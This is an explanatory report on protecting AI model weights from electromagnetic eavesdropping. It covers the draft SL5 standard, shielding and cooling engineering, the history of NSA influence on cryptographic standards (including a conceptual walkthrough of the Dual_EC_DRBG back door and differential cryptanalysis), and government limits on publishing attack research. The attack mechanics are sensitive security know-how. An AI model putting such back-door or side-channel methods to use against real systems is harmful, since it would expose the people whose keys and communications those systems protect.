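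The Foundation for American Innovation compared a set of widely used standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models for a single owner. The set included SP 800-53, the international security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. The foundation found that data center standards "rarely recommend sufficient emanations controls" except for classified environments. It thinks the standards were designed for other places, not that they are bad. It recommends that companies start from NIST's high baseline and write an overlay for AI. This plan is practical, but the high baseline omits PE-19, so whoever writes the overlay has to remember to add it.

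With input from 21 experts, IAPS concluded that today's AI hardware is "likely poorly defended" against side-channel attacks and hard for independent researchers to study because the designs are proprietary. This is expert judgment, not measurement. If outsiders cannot study a chip properly, a standards body has little public data from which to set a limit on its emissions. IAPS also found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers, and recommended that NIST develop one with the NSA's AI security center, other departments and industry. It wanted the work done in phases, starting with current best practice and later adding protection against the most capable states.

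### RAND's five levels

The most ambitious attempt at that later phase takes its target from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. RAND identified 38 ways to attack an AI company and defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
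| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

At each of RAND's first four security levels, the system would *likely* stop the attackers that level covers, but at Security Level 5 (SL5), RAND expects only that it *could plausibly* do so.

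Level 5 attackers have a hundred times the budget of level 4 attackers. The price of an antenna is irrelevant to them, and they could rent the building next door for years. Their expertise is also years ahead of anything public. Anyone writing a public rule on emanations can rely only on published experiments, so a standard for level 5 needs either a large safety margin or advice from people who know what intelligence services can achieve.

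### The task force

The SL5 Task Force started work in March 2025 as a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. Lisa Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, lead it. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force aims to let American AI companies reach level 5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. Its executive track brings together decision makers from AI companies, chip suppliers, data center operators and national security. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, has proposed a larger, national effort to reach the same level (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

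Six people wrote the draft: Thiergart, Reiner, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio and a contributor credited only as Guy. A technical group of about 100 people supported them. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the group as including security engineers from leading AI companies, data center providers and "government security specialists." Reiner is a former official, but he worked on South Asia policy at President Obama's National Security Council. The description does not give the specialists' names or former agencies, so readers cannot tell whether anyone with TEMPEST experience checked the passages on emanations.

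Version 0.1 of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in March 2026. Like NIST's supercomputer document, it is an overlay on SP 800-53, but NIST did not issue it and no company has to follow it. Its 43 controls concentrate on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. The aim is to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Later versions will add the many ordinary controls a complete standard needs, starting from the Pentagon's requirements for Secret cloud services.

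A working copy of the web edition, marked as updated on June 4, 2026, is still version 0.1. Its requirements for shielded buildings and racks are the same as in March.

### What the draft requires

A company protecting its newest model at level 5 would put every machine that can read the weights into a Weight Enclave, a small network with no direct outside connections and a strict limit on how much data can leave. Other research computers that use the model's answers would sit on a larger network, also cut off from the internet. Both networks must be inside a Red Zone, an area built largely to the rules for a SCIF.

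Under the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, the Red Zone must have TEMPEST countermeasures that follow TEMPEST/1-92, the NSA's 1992 laboratory standard. These include radio shielding around the zone, power equipment that stops signals from leaving on the power lines, and a ban on wireless devices. The task force's *Security Architecture Overview* adds a second layer only for machines that process the protected models, placing them in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, a specification for metal enclosures. MIRI gives a figure of about 100 decibels for enclosures built to an NSA specification, which is a rough guide to how strong the racks' shielding is.

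The PE-19(1) entry repeats the 1992 requirement. It improves on NIST's text by making an optional control mandatory and extending it to information that no government has classified.

The draft is weaker on the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. They must meet FIPS 140-3 at grade 3, which a device can reach without any test for leaking signals. The draft partly compensates by placing two devices from different suppliers one after the other, so that an eavesdropper would have to recover two keys. It also notes that the government and its contractors can use devices with the NSA's Type 1 certification, a higher standard. The NSA evaluates the emissions of these devices. One of the draft's open questions is whether grade 3 certification is good enough against a level 5 attacker.

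### The documents behind the requirements

A company that tries to comply will need the two NSA documents. The draft's reference list links to copies of both on unofficial archives, one of them a mirror of Cryptome, a website that collects government documents. A security manager cannot easily check that these copies are complete and unaltered.

| Document | Subject | What outsiders can read | Newer version |
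|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPEST/1-92 | Emission limits and laboratory tests for equipment | Parts that the government released in 1999, without the limits or most test procedures | None publicly confirmed |
| NSA 94-106 | Attenuation and testing of shielded enclosures | Copies on unofficial archives | None publicly confirmed |
| Technical specifications for ICD 705, version 1.5 (2020) | Construction of SCIFs | The complete text, from ODNI | Version 1.5.1 (2021) |

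The 1992 document is the most problematic. Its limits are classified, and the draft replaces government clearances with a private vetting system, so even an employee who passed the draft's strictest background checks would have no right to see the limits. A laboratory with access to them may not be free to test equipment for a customer without a government sponsor.

Second, the document is for testing equipment, not for designing buildings. A laboratory uses it to measure the emissions from a single piece of equipment, such as a server, and compare them with a limit. A builder needs to know how much a wall should attenuate emissions, which also depends on the number of servers and the distance to the fence. NSTISS's separate guidance on installation dates from 1995, and the government replaced it in 2014. The draft lists neither version in its references.

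A restricted successor may also exist, although the Pentagon still treated the 1992 document as current in 2019. If so, a company that followed the draft would unknowingly be working to outdated requirements.

NSA 94-106 is much easier to use. It specifies how well an enclosure must block signals and how to test this, and manufacturers can run the test without knowing what is inside. The US military's building specifications cite it openly. One of them, NAVFAC's *TEMPEST [Demountable] [Transportable] [Modular] Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), was revised in May and still uses it as a test method. Its reference list dates NSA 94-106 to 1964, but the NSA issued it in 1994. The wrong date probably comes from confusion with an older NSA specification.

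The NAVFAC text also contains the kind of numbers that are missing from PE-19. For shielded rooms under 50 square meters that can be taken apart and moved, the default is at least 60 decibels of attenuation for electric fields and radio waves from 1 kilohertz to 18 gigahertz. Magnetic fields are harder to block at low frequencies, so the requirement for them rises from 20 decibels at 10 kilohertz to 50 at 10 megahertz. The contractor must hire an independent laboratory or consultant to test the finished room.

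Designers can change these default figures for each project. The specification urges them to consult a certified TEMPEST authority before they start, because otherwise they might buy countermeasures they don't need or leave out ones they do. It also warns that combining the project's location with its shielding requirement could raise the document's classification. Although the 60-decibel figure is public and a base's address may be too, if one base needed far more shielding than another, the difference could reveal what the government knows about spies nearby.

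### Fitting an AI rack into a shielded box

The draft's rack requirement is also difficult to meet in practice because manufacturers designed commercially available shielded racks for much smaller loads. Spectrum Control's *EMSEC Cabinets* lists at least 60 decibels of shielding between 100 megahertz and 1 gigahertz for the company's standard cabinets, and at least 100 decibels up to 18 gigahertz for other versions. These are the manufacturer's own figures, and a buyer would still have to test the cabinet with its equipment installed.

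A shielded rack from ETS-Lindgren (2026) draws its electricity through two filters rated at 16 amperes each, which together can carry about 7.4 kilowatts at 230 volts. Nvidia's latest open rack design supports up to 250 kilowatts (Mitchell, 2026, *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds*), about 34 times as much. Larger filters exist, but using them would require designing and testing a new enclosure.

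Cooling is harder still. The ETS-Lindgren rack's fans blow air through a metal honeycomb. Radio waves below a cutoff frequency cannot travel through a narrow metal tube, so air gets out but most of the signal does not. For an air-filled round tube, the cutoff in gigahertz is about 176 divided by the diameter in millimeters. Well below the cutoff, the tube weakens a signal by roughly 32 decibels per diameter of length, so a tube a little over three diameters long weakens it by 100 decibels.

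Nvidia's design uses liquid cooling, which needs pipes. A pipe 50 millimeters wide would let through signals above about 3.5 gigahertz if it contained only air. Water lowers this cutoff about ninefold, although it also absorbs part of the signal. An engineer could divide the flow among many narrow metal tubes, but this would require more powerful pumps and add joints that can leak water. Network cables are easier to shield because signals can leave a shielded rack as light in glass fiber.

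A company could avoid much of this by shielding the whole room and using ordinary racks inside it, which would require fewer doors, filters and pipe openings in total. But the shield would not protect against a receiver hidden inside the room or carried in by a technician. The draft leaves undecided whether Weight Enclaves need separation at the rack, room or building level.

### What the authors leave open

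The March draft's appendix lists unresolved questions. Those on emanations include which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone belongs to, whether racks need the full NSA 94-106 attenuation or a lower figure, and how to isolate power and cooling systems that several Red Zones share. A company that wants to be ready by 2028 may have to order its racks and walls before these questions are settled.

A TEMPEST zone describes how close an attacker can get. NATO's scheme has three equipment levels. The strictest is for situations where an eavesdropper could be about one meter away, for example in the next room. The other two are for distances of about 20 and 100 meters, where the signal in open air is 26 and 40 decibels weaker than at one meter. The scheme's outline is public, but the emission limits for each level are classified.

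The zone and the rack attenuation are really one problem. In decibels, the shielding a site needs is roughly:

attenuation = S − 20 × log₁₀(d)

Here d is the attacker's distance in meters, and S is how far the signal at one meter exceeds the weakest signal the attacker can use. If S is 60 decibels, a site whose fence keeps everyone 100 meters away needs 20 decibels of shielding, and a site where an attacker can get a receiver to within 10 meters needs 40. The full 100 decibels would be excessive in both cases. If the company overestimates S by 40 decibels, it pays for unnecessary shielding, but if it underestimates S by that much, an eavesdropper needs only about one ten-thousandth as many traces as the company planned for.

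A company controls the land around its site and can hire a laboratory to measure how strongly its racks radiate. It is harder for the company to estimate the weakest signal an attacker could use, because that depends on the attacker. Intelligence agencies probably have better estimates of this than anyone outside them. The emission limits in TEMPEST/1-92 must reflect such an estimate, but limits set in 1992 may be far too loose against a modern attacker, or too strict for a noisy hall full of accelerators.

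The agencies may not have the complete answer either, because someone would have to measure each new generation of AI racks and work out which part of the signal carries information. Cloud companies that run accelerators in classified regions may have had such measurements made, though no public source shows this. If such measurements exist, they could help answer the question about racks, and the government could release the answer as a sanitized requirement.

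A government official accredits a SCIF, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building. The authors ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The doubt is reasonable, since that person works for the company that loses money when a building opens late.

No classified file can settle this question, although government inspectors could help by reporting how often contractors' buildings fail their first inspection. The answer also depends on the requirement. An outside laboratory can measure whether a rack provides 100 decibels of shielding, and the company can publish the result. NAVFAC already requires a similar independent test for its shielded rooms. Self-certification could work reasonably well for that requirement if the draft added an outside test. But neither the security officer nor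 an uncleared laboratory can confirm that a site meets limits they are not allowed to read.

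## How secret knowledge shaped earlier cryptographic standards

Companies have had to trust unexplained encryption requirements before. Since the 1970s the NSA has helped write public encryption standards while keeping some of its reasons secret. In four cases, outsiders later learned most of those reasons. The first standard contained protection against a secret attack, but the NSA also pushed for a shorter key. The agency repaired the second standard. It very probably put a back door, a hidden weakness that lets its maker read protected messages, into the third. For the fourth, it supplied numbers that some people distrusted for 26 years but that turned out to be ordinary.

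### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which later became NIST, invited proposals for a cipher that civilian agencies and companies could use. Military ciphers were secret, and few people outside government knew how to judge one. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a history of the project, the bureau therefore asked the NSA to help evaluate the candidates. IBM submitted a cipher that grew out of its work on protecting cash machines, and NBS adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

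DES scrambles 64 bits of text at a time in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight small tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Without the tables, anyone could undo the cipher with simple algebra, so its security depends on their contents.

An attack called differential cryptanalysis looks for patterns in the tables. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a few known bits. Before each table, DES combines the message with secret key bits using an operation called XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Both messages meet the same key bits, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them:

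(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

If a and b are bits from the two messages, k is the key bit and ⊕ means XOR, then (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b. The attacker therefore knows how the inputs to a table differ without knowing the key. If the inputs to the first table differ by 110100, for example, the outputs differ by 0010 in 8 of the 32 possible pairs, whereas an even spread over the 16 possible differences would give 2. The attacker chains such likely differences through the rounds and encrypts many pairs of messages. A pair that ends with the predicted difference reveals part of the key.

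*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) disclosed that IBM's designers, including Don Coppersmith himself, knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. They required that changing one input bit of a table change at least two output bits, so that differences spread to more tables. They also arranged the tables to weaken the attacker's best pattern of differences, which succeeds with a probability of 35/8192, or about 1 in 234, for every two rounds. An attacker has to get the pattern through about 12 rounds, so it must succeed six times in a row, a chance of about 1 in 160 trillion. The target's own machine would have to encrypt roughly 160 trillion messages, which makes the attack impractical.

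Outsiders could read the complete cipher, including its tables, but not the rules used to design the tables. Mathematicians at a workshop noticed that the tables had a non-random structure, according to the NBS report. They could not tell whether it was a protection or a trap. IBM withheld some of its design rules, explaining that the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the cipher and had asked the company not to discuss it. Coppersmith explains that publishing the rules would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, which worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

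The method stayed secret for 16 years, until Sean Murphy published it in 1990. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon applied it to DES and found that the cipher's tables resisted it unusually well.

It is still unclear how much of this protection came from the NSA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's staff report, *Unclassified Summary* (1978), concluded that the agency had "indirectly assisted" with the tables and had not tampered with the design. Coppersmith describes the tables as IBM's work. But according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), Dickie George, an NSA official who had helped evaluate DES, told a conference that year, "We had to change the S-boxes." George had spent a year reconstructing the story from old papers and found that different NSA teams' notes did not always agree.

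The secret knowledge also had a gap. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, an attack that needs less text than differential cryptanalysis. It exploits tables whose output is too close to a simple sum of input bits. IBM had a rule against this for each output bit but, as far as Coppersmith could remember, none for combinations of output bits. A stricter rule would have made DES stronger. The attack was still impractical, so the gap did little harm, but outside mathematicians could not point it out before the standard was final.

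The NSA's other change weakened the cipher. IBM had started with a 64-bit key, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every key could finish 256 times sooner than with the 64-bit key. The Senate committee reported only that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient."

Outsiders could examine this change more easily than the tables, because they could count the bits and look up the price of chips. At a workshop in 1976, most participants thought a machine to try every key would cost $10 million to $12 million, take 2 to 10 years to build and need another six months to 10 years to run. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do the job in a day. The committee's experts mostly considered DES safe for at least 5 to 10 years, which proved right. In 1998 a $220,000 machine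 found a key in a few days, Schneier recounts in *The Legacy of DES*. By then NIST had begun looking for a replacement, but many products still used DES.

### The correction to SHA

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signature software signs this fingerprint instead of the whole file. Someone who can make two different files with the same fingerprint (a collision) can get a signature on a harmless contract and attach it to a fraudulent one.

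NIST adopted the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), an NSA design with a 160-bit fingerprint, in May 1993. The next year NIST announced that "government mathematicians" had discovered a "minor flaw" in it. The formal notice, NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994), used stronger language, describing the standard as "less secure than had been thought." The final notice, in the Federal Register (1995), added one operation, a circular left shift, which "improves the security provided by this standard," but NIST did not publish the flaw.

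The shift affects how SHA stretches its input. SHA takes 16 words of 32 bits each and makes 64 more by combining earlier ones. In the corrected version, called SHA-1, each new word is:

W[t] = (W[t−3] ⊕ W[t−8] ⊕ W[t−14] ⊕ W[t−16]) shifted one place left

The bit that falls off the left end returns on the right. The original version used the same formula without the shift, so each bit of a new word depended only on the bits in the same position in earlier words. An attacker could plan a change in one of the 32 bit positions and ignore the other 31 during this stage. The shift moves each change into the neighboring position, so a small change soon spreads.

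Anyone could compare the two versions and see that the added step required almost no extra computation and was unlikely to do harm. But outsiders could not tell how serious the flaw was, so a company that had built the 1993 version into a chip could not judge whether to replace the chip immediately or wait for the next model.

The answer came in 1998, when the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on the original version. It would find a collision in about 2⁶¹ steps, making it about 500,000 times faster than trying files at random, which takes about 2⁸⁰. The attack did not work on SHA-1. Joux and colleagues produced an actual collision in the original version in 2004.

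The correction strengthened the design but did not make it permanently secure. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues described a faster way to find SHA-1 collisions, and in 2017 researchers from Google and a Dutch institute produced one. The public record does not show whether the NSA foresaw these attacks in 1995, or whether the flaw its mathematicians had found was the one Chabaud and Joux used.

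### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. The NSA developed a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in the early 2000s, and NIST published it in 2006 alongside three others.

It uses points on an elliptic curve, which are solutions to a certain kind of equation. Mathematicians have a rule for adding two points to get a third, so they can multiply a point Q by a whole number s. For example, 3Q means Q + Q + Q. A computer can quickly calculate sQ from s and Q, but no known method can find s from Q and sQ in a reasonable time if the numbers are large enough.

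The standard specifies two points, P and Q. The generator also keeps a secret number s, called its state. At each step it does two things:

1. It calculates sQ, takes the point's x-coordinate, drops the first 16 bits and outputs the rest.
2. It calculates sP and uses the x-coordinate as its next state.

Now suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. After seeing one output, they try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, which gives a list of candidates for the point sQ. They multiply each candidate by d. For the correct one:

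d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. If s were 9 and d were 5, for example, the observer would multiply 9Q by 5 to get 45Q, which is the same point as 9P because P is 5Q. The observer uses the next output to identify the right candidate and can then calculate everything the generator produces, including other people's keys.

Finding d from P and Q is as hard as finding s, so an outsider can't do it. But whoever chooses the points can pick Q and d first and then calculate P. Outsiders could check the arithmetic in the standard, but not whether the NSA had kept d. When one of the standard's writers asked in 2004 where the points came from, the answer was that "NSA had told not to talk about it," according to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*.

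By 2006 researchers had shown that the generator's output was not random enough. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points could know d. The generator was also very slow. In about 2004, before NIST approved it, the security company RSA had made it the default in BSAFE, a library that other companies built into their products. RSA kept that default until September 2013, despite the warnings. The cryptographer Matthew Green called the implications "staggering" in *RSA warns developers not to use RSA products* (2013). Reuters later reported that RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made the generator the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

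In September 2013 the New York Times reported that memos leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had created the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG with a back door. NIST advised people to stop using the generator that month and removed it from the final standard in 2015. In *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, Green writes that the back door probably exists and that the leaks effectively confirmed it. The NSA has never published d, the secret number needed to use the back door, or admitted having it. Its research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop its support for the generator after a 2007 warning about the possible back door was "regrettable."

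Someone other than its maker can also exploit a back door of this kind. Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls with its own Q, which should have shut the NSA out. In 2015 the company disclosed that someone had tampered with its software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with a different one and could probably read customers' protected connections.

### The seeds of the NIST curves

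In 2000 NIST published a set of recommended elliptic curves for digital signatures. One of them, P-256, now protects a large share of internet traffic. It has the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, and its security depends partly on the number b. The NSA produced b by feeding a 160-bit number called a seed into SHA-1. Nobody knew how to work backwards through SHA-1 from a chosen b to a seed, so the agency couldn't pick a weak curve directly. But it could have tried different seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only the NSA knew about.

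Anyone could confirm that each seed produced its curve and that the curve passed every public test. But the public did not know how the agency had chosen the seeds, because it supplied them "with no explanation or justification," according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

Most specialists were not very worried. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015) that the NSA was unlikely to have known in the 1990s of a weakness that public researchers had still not found. But in 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a search that could have drawn on about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds, enough for the agency to have found a curve with an extremely rare weakness.

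The best available explanation for the NIST elliptic curve seeds was that Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible, had reportedly hashed a joke sentence such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words. Solinas died in early 2023. That year, *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, offered a reward for the missing sentences, and people tried to guess them as they would guess a password.

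In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude how the NIST elliptic curve seeds were produced, without mentioning the theory about sentences. Claude solved the problem in under 30 minutes (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*). The NSA's program had generated the seeds with drand48, an ordinary Unix random number function, using the clock to set its starting value. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997. The program then tried 20-byte numbers one after another, and the 1,842nd became the published seed.

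Anyone with a computer can check this. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes rewriting the method as a short program and getting the same seeds. It remains unexplained why about half of the seeds that meet all the known conditions never appeared in the standard. For P-256, the program had already passed a suitable seed at number 876. Valsorda suspects a bug might be the cause.

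Even if the NSA had skipped those seeds on purpose, it would have had little room to cheat. Valsorda's estimate assumes the agency could have chosen any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable seeds after it. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so the agency would have had about a billion (2³⁰) choices. Bernstein and Lange's search needed about a trillion times as many.

The NSA could have ended the doubts in 2000 by publishing the program and the clock times, without revealing any secret attack. When people later looked for the records, they could not find them.

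### The rules after 2013

Section 20 of the NIST Act, as Congress amended it in 2002, still requires NIST to consult the NSA and several other agencies when it develops information security standards. The consultation is supposed to avoid duplicated work and keep NIST's standards compatible with those for national security systems. NIST does not have to accept the NSA's advice. In 2014 a House committee voted to remove the NSA from the agencies NIST must consult, but the change never became law. The requirement covers information security in general, so NIST would also have to consult the NSA about a standard on emanations from AI hardware.

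After the Snowden leaks, NIST asked a panel of outside experts to review how it writes cryptographic standards. The panel included Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, and Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet. Its 2014 report advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards, had turned to the NSA in the 1970s because it lacked this expertise, and thirty years later it accepted Dual_EC_DRBG without being able to say where its points came from. Rivest also recommended changing the signature standard because the seeds used to generate its curves were unexplained. NIST kept the curves but approved alternatives in 2023.

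NISTIR 7977, completed in March 2016, sets out NIST's new process. It commits NIST to publish drafts, invite comments and explain how it dealt with them, and it lists transparency and technical merit among its principles. NIST also prefers open competitions for major new ciphers. In the competition it had already held to replace DES, cryptographers from around the world submitted designs with their reasons, then attacked each other's entries. The NSA could review the candidates but did not supply the winning design.

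NISTIR 7977 would be of limited help with emanations. It applies to cryptographic standards, so NIST would have to choose to follow it for a rule on shielding. If the reason for such a rule is classified, NIST can't publish that reason, however open the rest of the process is.

### A shielding limit without its reasons

A published limit on emissions would resemble some of these cases more than others. The table compares what outsiders could check when each requirement appeared.

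| Requirement | Open to checking | Taken on trust | What settled the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES tables | The complete tables | The reason for their pattern | Open research, 1990 |
| DES key length | The number of bits and the rough cost of an attack | How much the NSA could spend on an attack | A cheap code-breaking machine, 1998 |
| SHA correction | The added operation | The flaw it repaired | Open research, 1998 |
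| Dual_EC_DRBG points | The arithmetic | Whether the NSA knew d | Leaked memos, 2013 |
| NIST curve seeds | That each seed produces its curve | How the NSA chose the seed | Claude's search, 2026 |
| A shielding limit | The attenuation of the finished room | Whether that attenuation is enough | Tests on real equipment, or a release by the agency |

Suppose NIST, on the NSA's advice, published a rule that AI servers need 80 decibels of shielding between 1 and 2 gigahertz, and gave no reason. A company could have a laboratory measure the finished room, but the result would not show whether 80 decibels would stop a foreign intelligence service.

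It would be hard to hide a back door in a rule that sets a minimum level of shielding. Extra shielding generally does not help an eavesdropper, so a company that distrusts the minimum can build to 100 decibels instead. The agency could still do harm by setting the minimum too low. The closest parallel is the DES key, whose length was public and whose critics argued about what an attacker could afford. If an attacker can make up for 10 decibels of shielding by collecting ten times as many traces, lowering the minimum by 24 decibels helps the attacker about as much as removing eight bits from a key. A rule that required a particular sealed filter from one supplier would need much more trust, because the buyer could not easily see what else was inside it.

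Mistakes in a shielding limit would probably take longer to find than mistakes in a cipher. Anyone can download a cipher and look for weaknesses on a laptop, and many people looked for them in DES. Researchers testing a limit for AI servers would need racks that cost millions of dollars and an owner willing to let them publish the results. Mistakes would also take longer to fix. Fixing SHA took one extra operation, but a company that had built a hall with 60 decibels of shielding might have to rebuild the walls.

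A published emission limit could also reveal part of the reason for it. A strict limit in one narrow band would show foreign engineers where to look for a signal, much as the Soviet limits on teletypewriters made the NSA suspicious after 1954. The tables in DES could similarly have revealed the attack they were designed to resist, although nobody published that attack until 13 years after NBS adopted the standard. An agency could hide the band by requiring the same strict limit at every frequency, but this would make the shielding more expensive.

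## How governments ask researchers to hold back attack findings

IBM kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s at the NSA's request, but a university mathematician who found the same attack could have published it immediately. The US government can order its own staff and contractors to keep a secret, but it has much weaker powers over research it does not own. In December 2026, news organizations reported that the NSA had used the mildest of these powers, a request, to stop work on code-breaking at three leading AI companies.

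### What the law can compel

The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. If an engineer at a chip company finds a way to read encryption keys from an accelerator's radio signal, without government money or help, officials can't classify the finding just because it alarms them. The Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for information about nuclear weapons design, which is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Congress has never passed such a rule for cryptography or leaking signals.

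The US government has more power if a researcher applies for a patent. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defense agencies inspect sensitive applications. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can keep renewing it. An inventor who deliberately violates it risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors who comply can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders are in force.

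Engineers who publish a paper and never seek a patent avoid this law. It therefore threatens defenses more than attacks, because few people patent an attack. A company that designs a chip that leaks less information probably wants to sell it, and so has a reason to patent the design. Paul Kocher's company, for example, patented countermeasures to power analysis and licensed them to chipmakers.

Export controls work through licenses. The Commerce Department's rules cover tools for breaking encryption and equipment that suppresses compromising emanations beyond what interference standards require. They also cover technical knowledge, so explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States can count as an export. But the rules exempt published information and university research meant for publication, so researchers who publish an attack usually need no license, while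 a company that keeps it confidential may need one before describing it to an employee who is a Chinese citizen.

US free-speech law limits the government's power to hold back findings. The Supreme Court presumes that prior restraints, orders that block publication in advance, are unconstitutional. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The presumption is not absolute, and in 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb for about six months, until similar information appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that export licensing of encryption source code violated mathematician Daniel Bernstein's right to free speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

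Review before publication is compulsory only for people who have agreed to it, as employees of intelligence agencies do. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits of a former CIA officer who had published a book without review.

An informal request has no legal force. Officials may try to persuade, but the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that they may not use threats to make a private company suppress someone's speech. A request from the NSA can be hard to tell from a threat, because the agency also decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models."

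### The dispute of 1977 to 1981

Academic cryptography barely existed before the mid-1970s. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineers' association IEEE, warning that talks at its coming conference might break weapons export rules. The NSA said Meyer had acted privately. At the conference that October, the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman presented his students' work for them. The university's lawyer had advised this because a court case would have been harder for students to withstand.

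That same month George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order, issued by the patent office at the NSA's request, under which he could be imprisoned for discussing his invention. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, had helped pay for the research and expected him to publish it. On the same day that Davida received his order, a group of inventors in Seattle received one covering a voice scrambler for radios and telephones.

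Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government lifted Davida's order in June. It lifted the Seattle group's order in October. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, later described the Davida order as a bureaucratic error. In May 1978 the Justice Department had advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required private researchers to get approval before publishing cryptographic ideas. Secrecy orders and export rules, the NSA's two strongest tools, now looked unreliable.

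Inman tried persuasion instead, arguing in a January 1979 speech that open research could reveal how the United States read foreign messages and help other countries improve their ciphers. He asked academics for a dialogue, but also suggested that Congress might have to restrict a core of critical information.

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, with Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel among its members. Its report of February 1981 proposed a voluntary review:

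1. The NSA would describe the subjects it was worried about and invite authors to send in their papers before publication.
2. It would respond quickly and explain any cuts it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
3. If the author objected, a five-member committee would advise both sides. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences.
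4. The author could publish anyway.

Davida dissented. He called the NSA's effort "unnecessary, divisive, wasteful, and chilling," and thought the agency should protect its advantage by staying ahead of other people's research.

Some authors sent papers to the NSA, but the arrangement gradually fell out of use. Authors who cared little about the NSA's worries could ignore it. The field also grew quickly. The first annual CRYPTO conference took place in August 1981, and academics published differential cryptanalysis in 1990.

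In 1989 the NSA objected to the publication of a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox employee and one of the students on whose behalf Hellman had spoken in 1977. Xerox withheld the paper, but John Gilmore, a computer activist, obtained a copy and posted it online. The government took no public action against him.

### The requests of 2026

According to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, December 6, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and NIST's AI center in the summer of 2026 that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results and use them to break encryption.

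This fear is partly about the companies' security, because a mathematical attack, like other research ideas, is short enough to steal easily. Officials would have one less reason to ask for a pause if they trusted the companies' buildings and staff.

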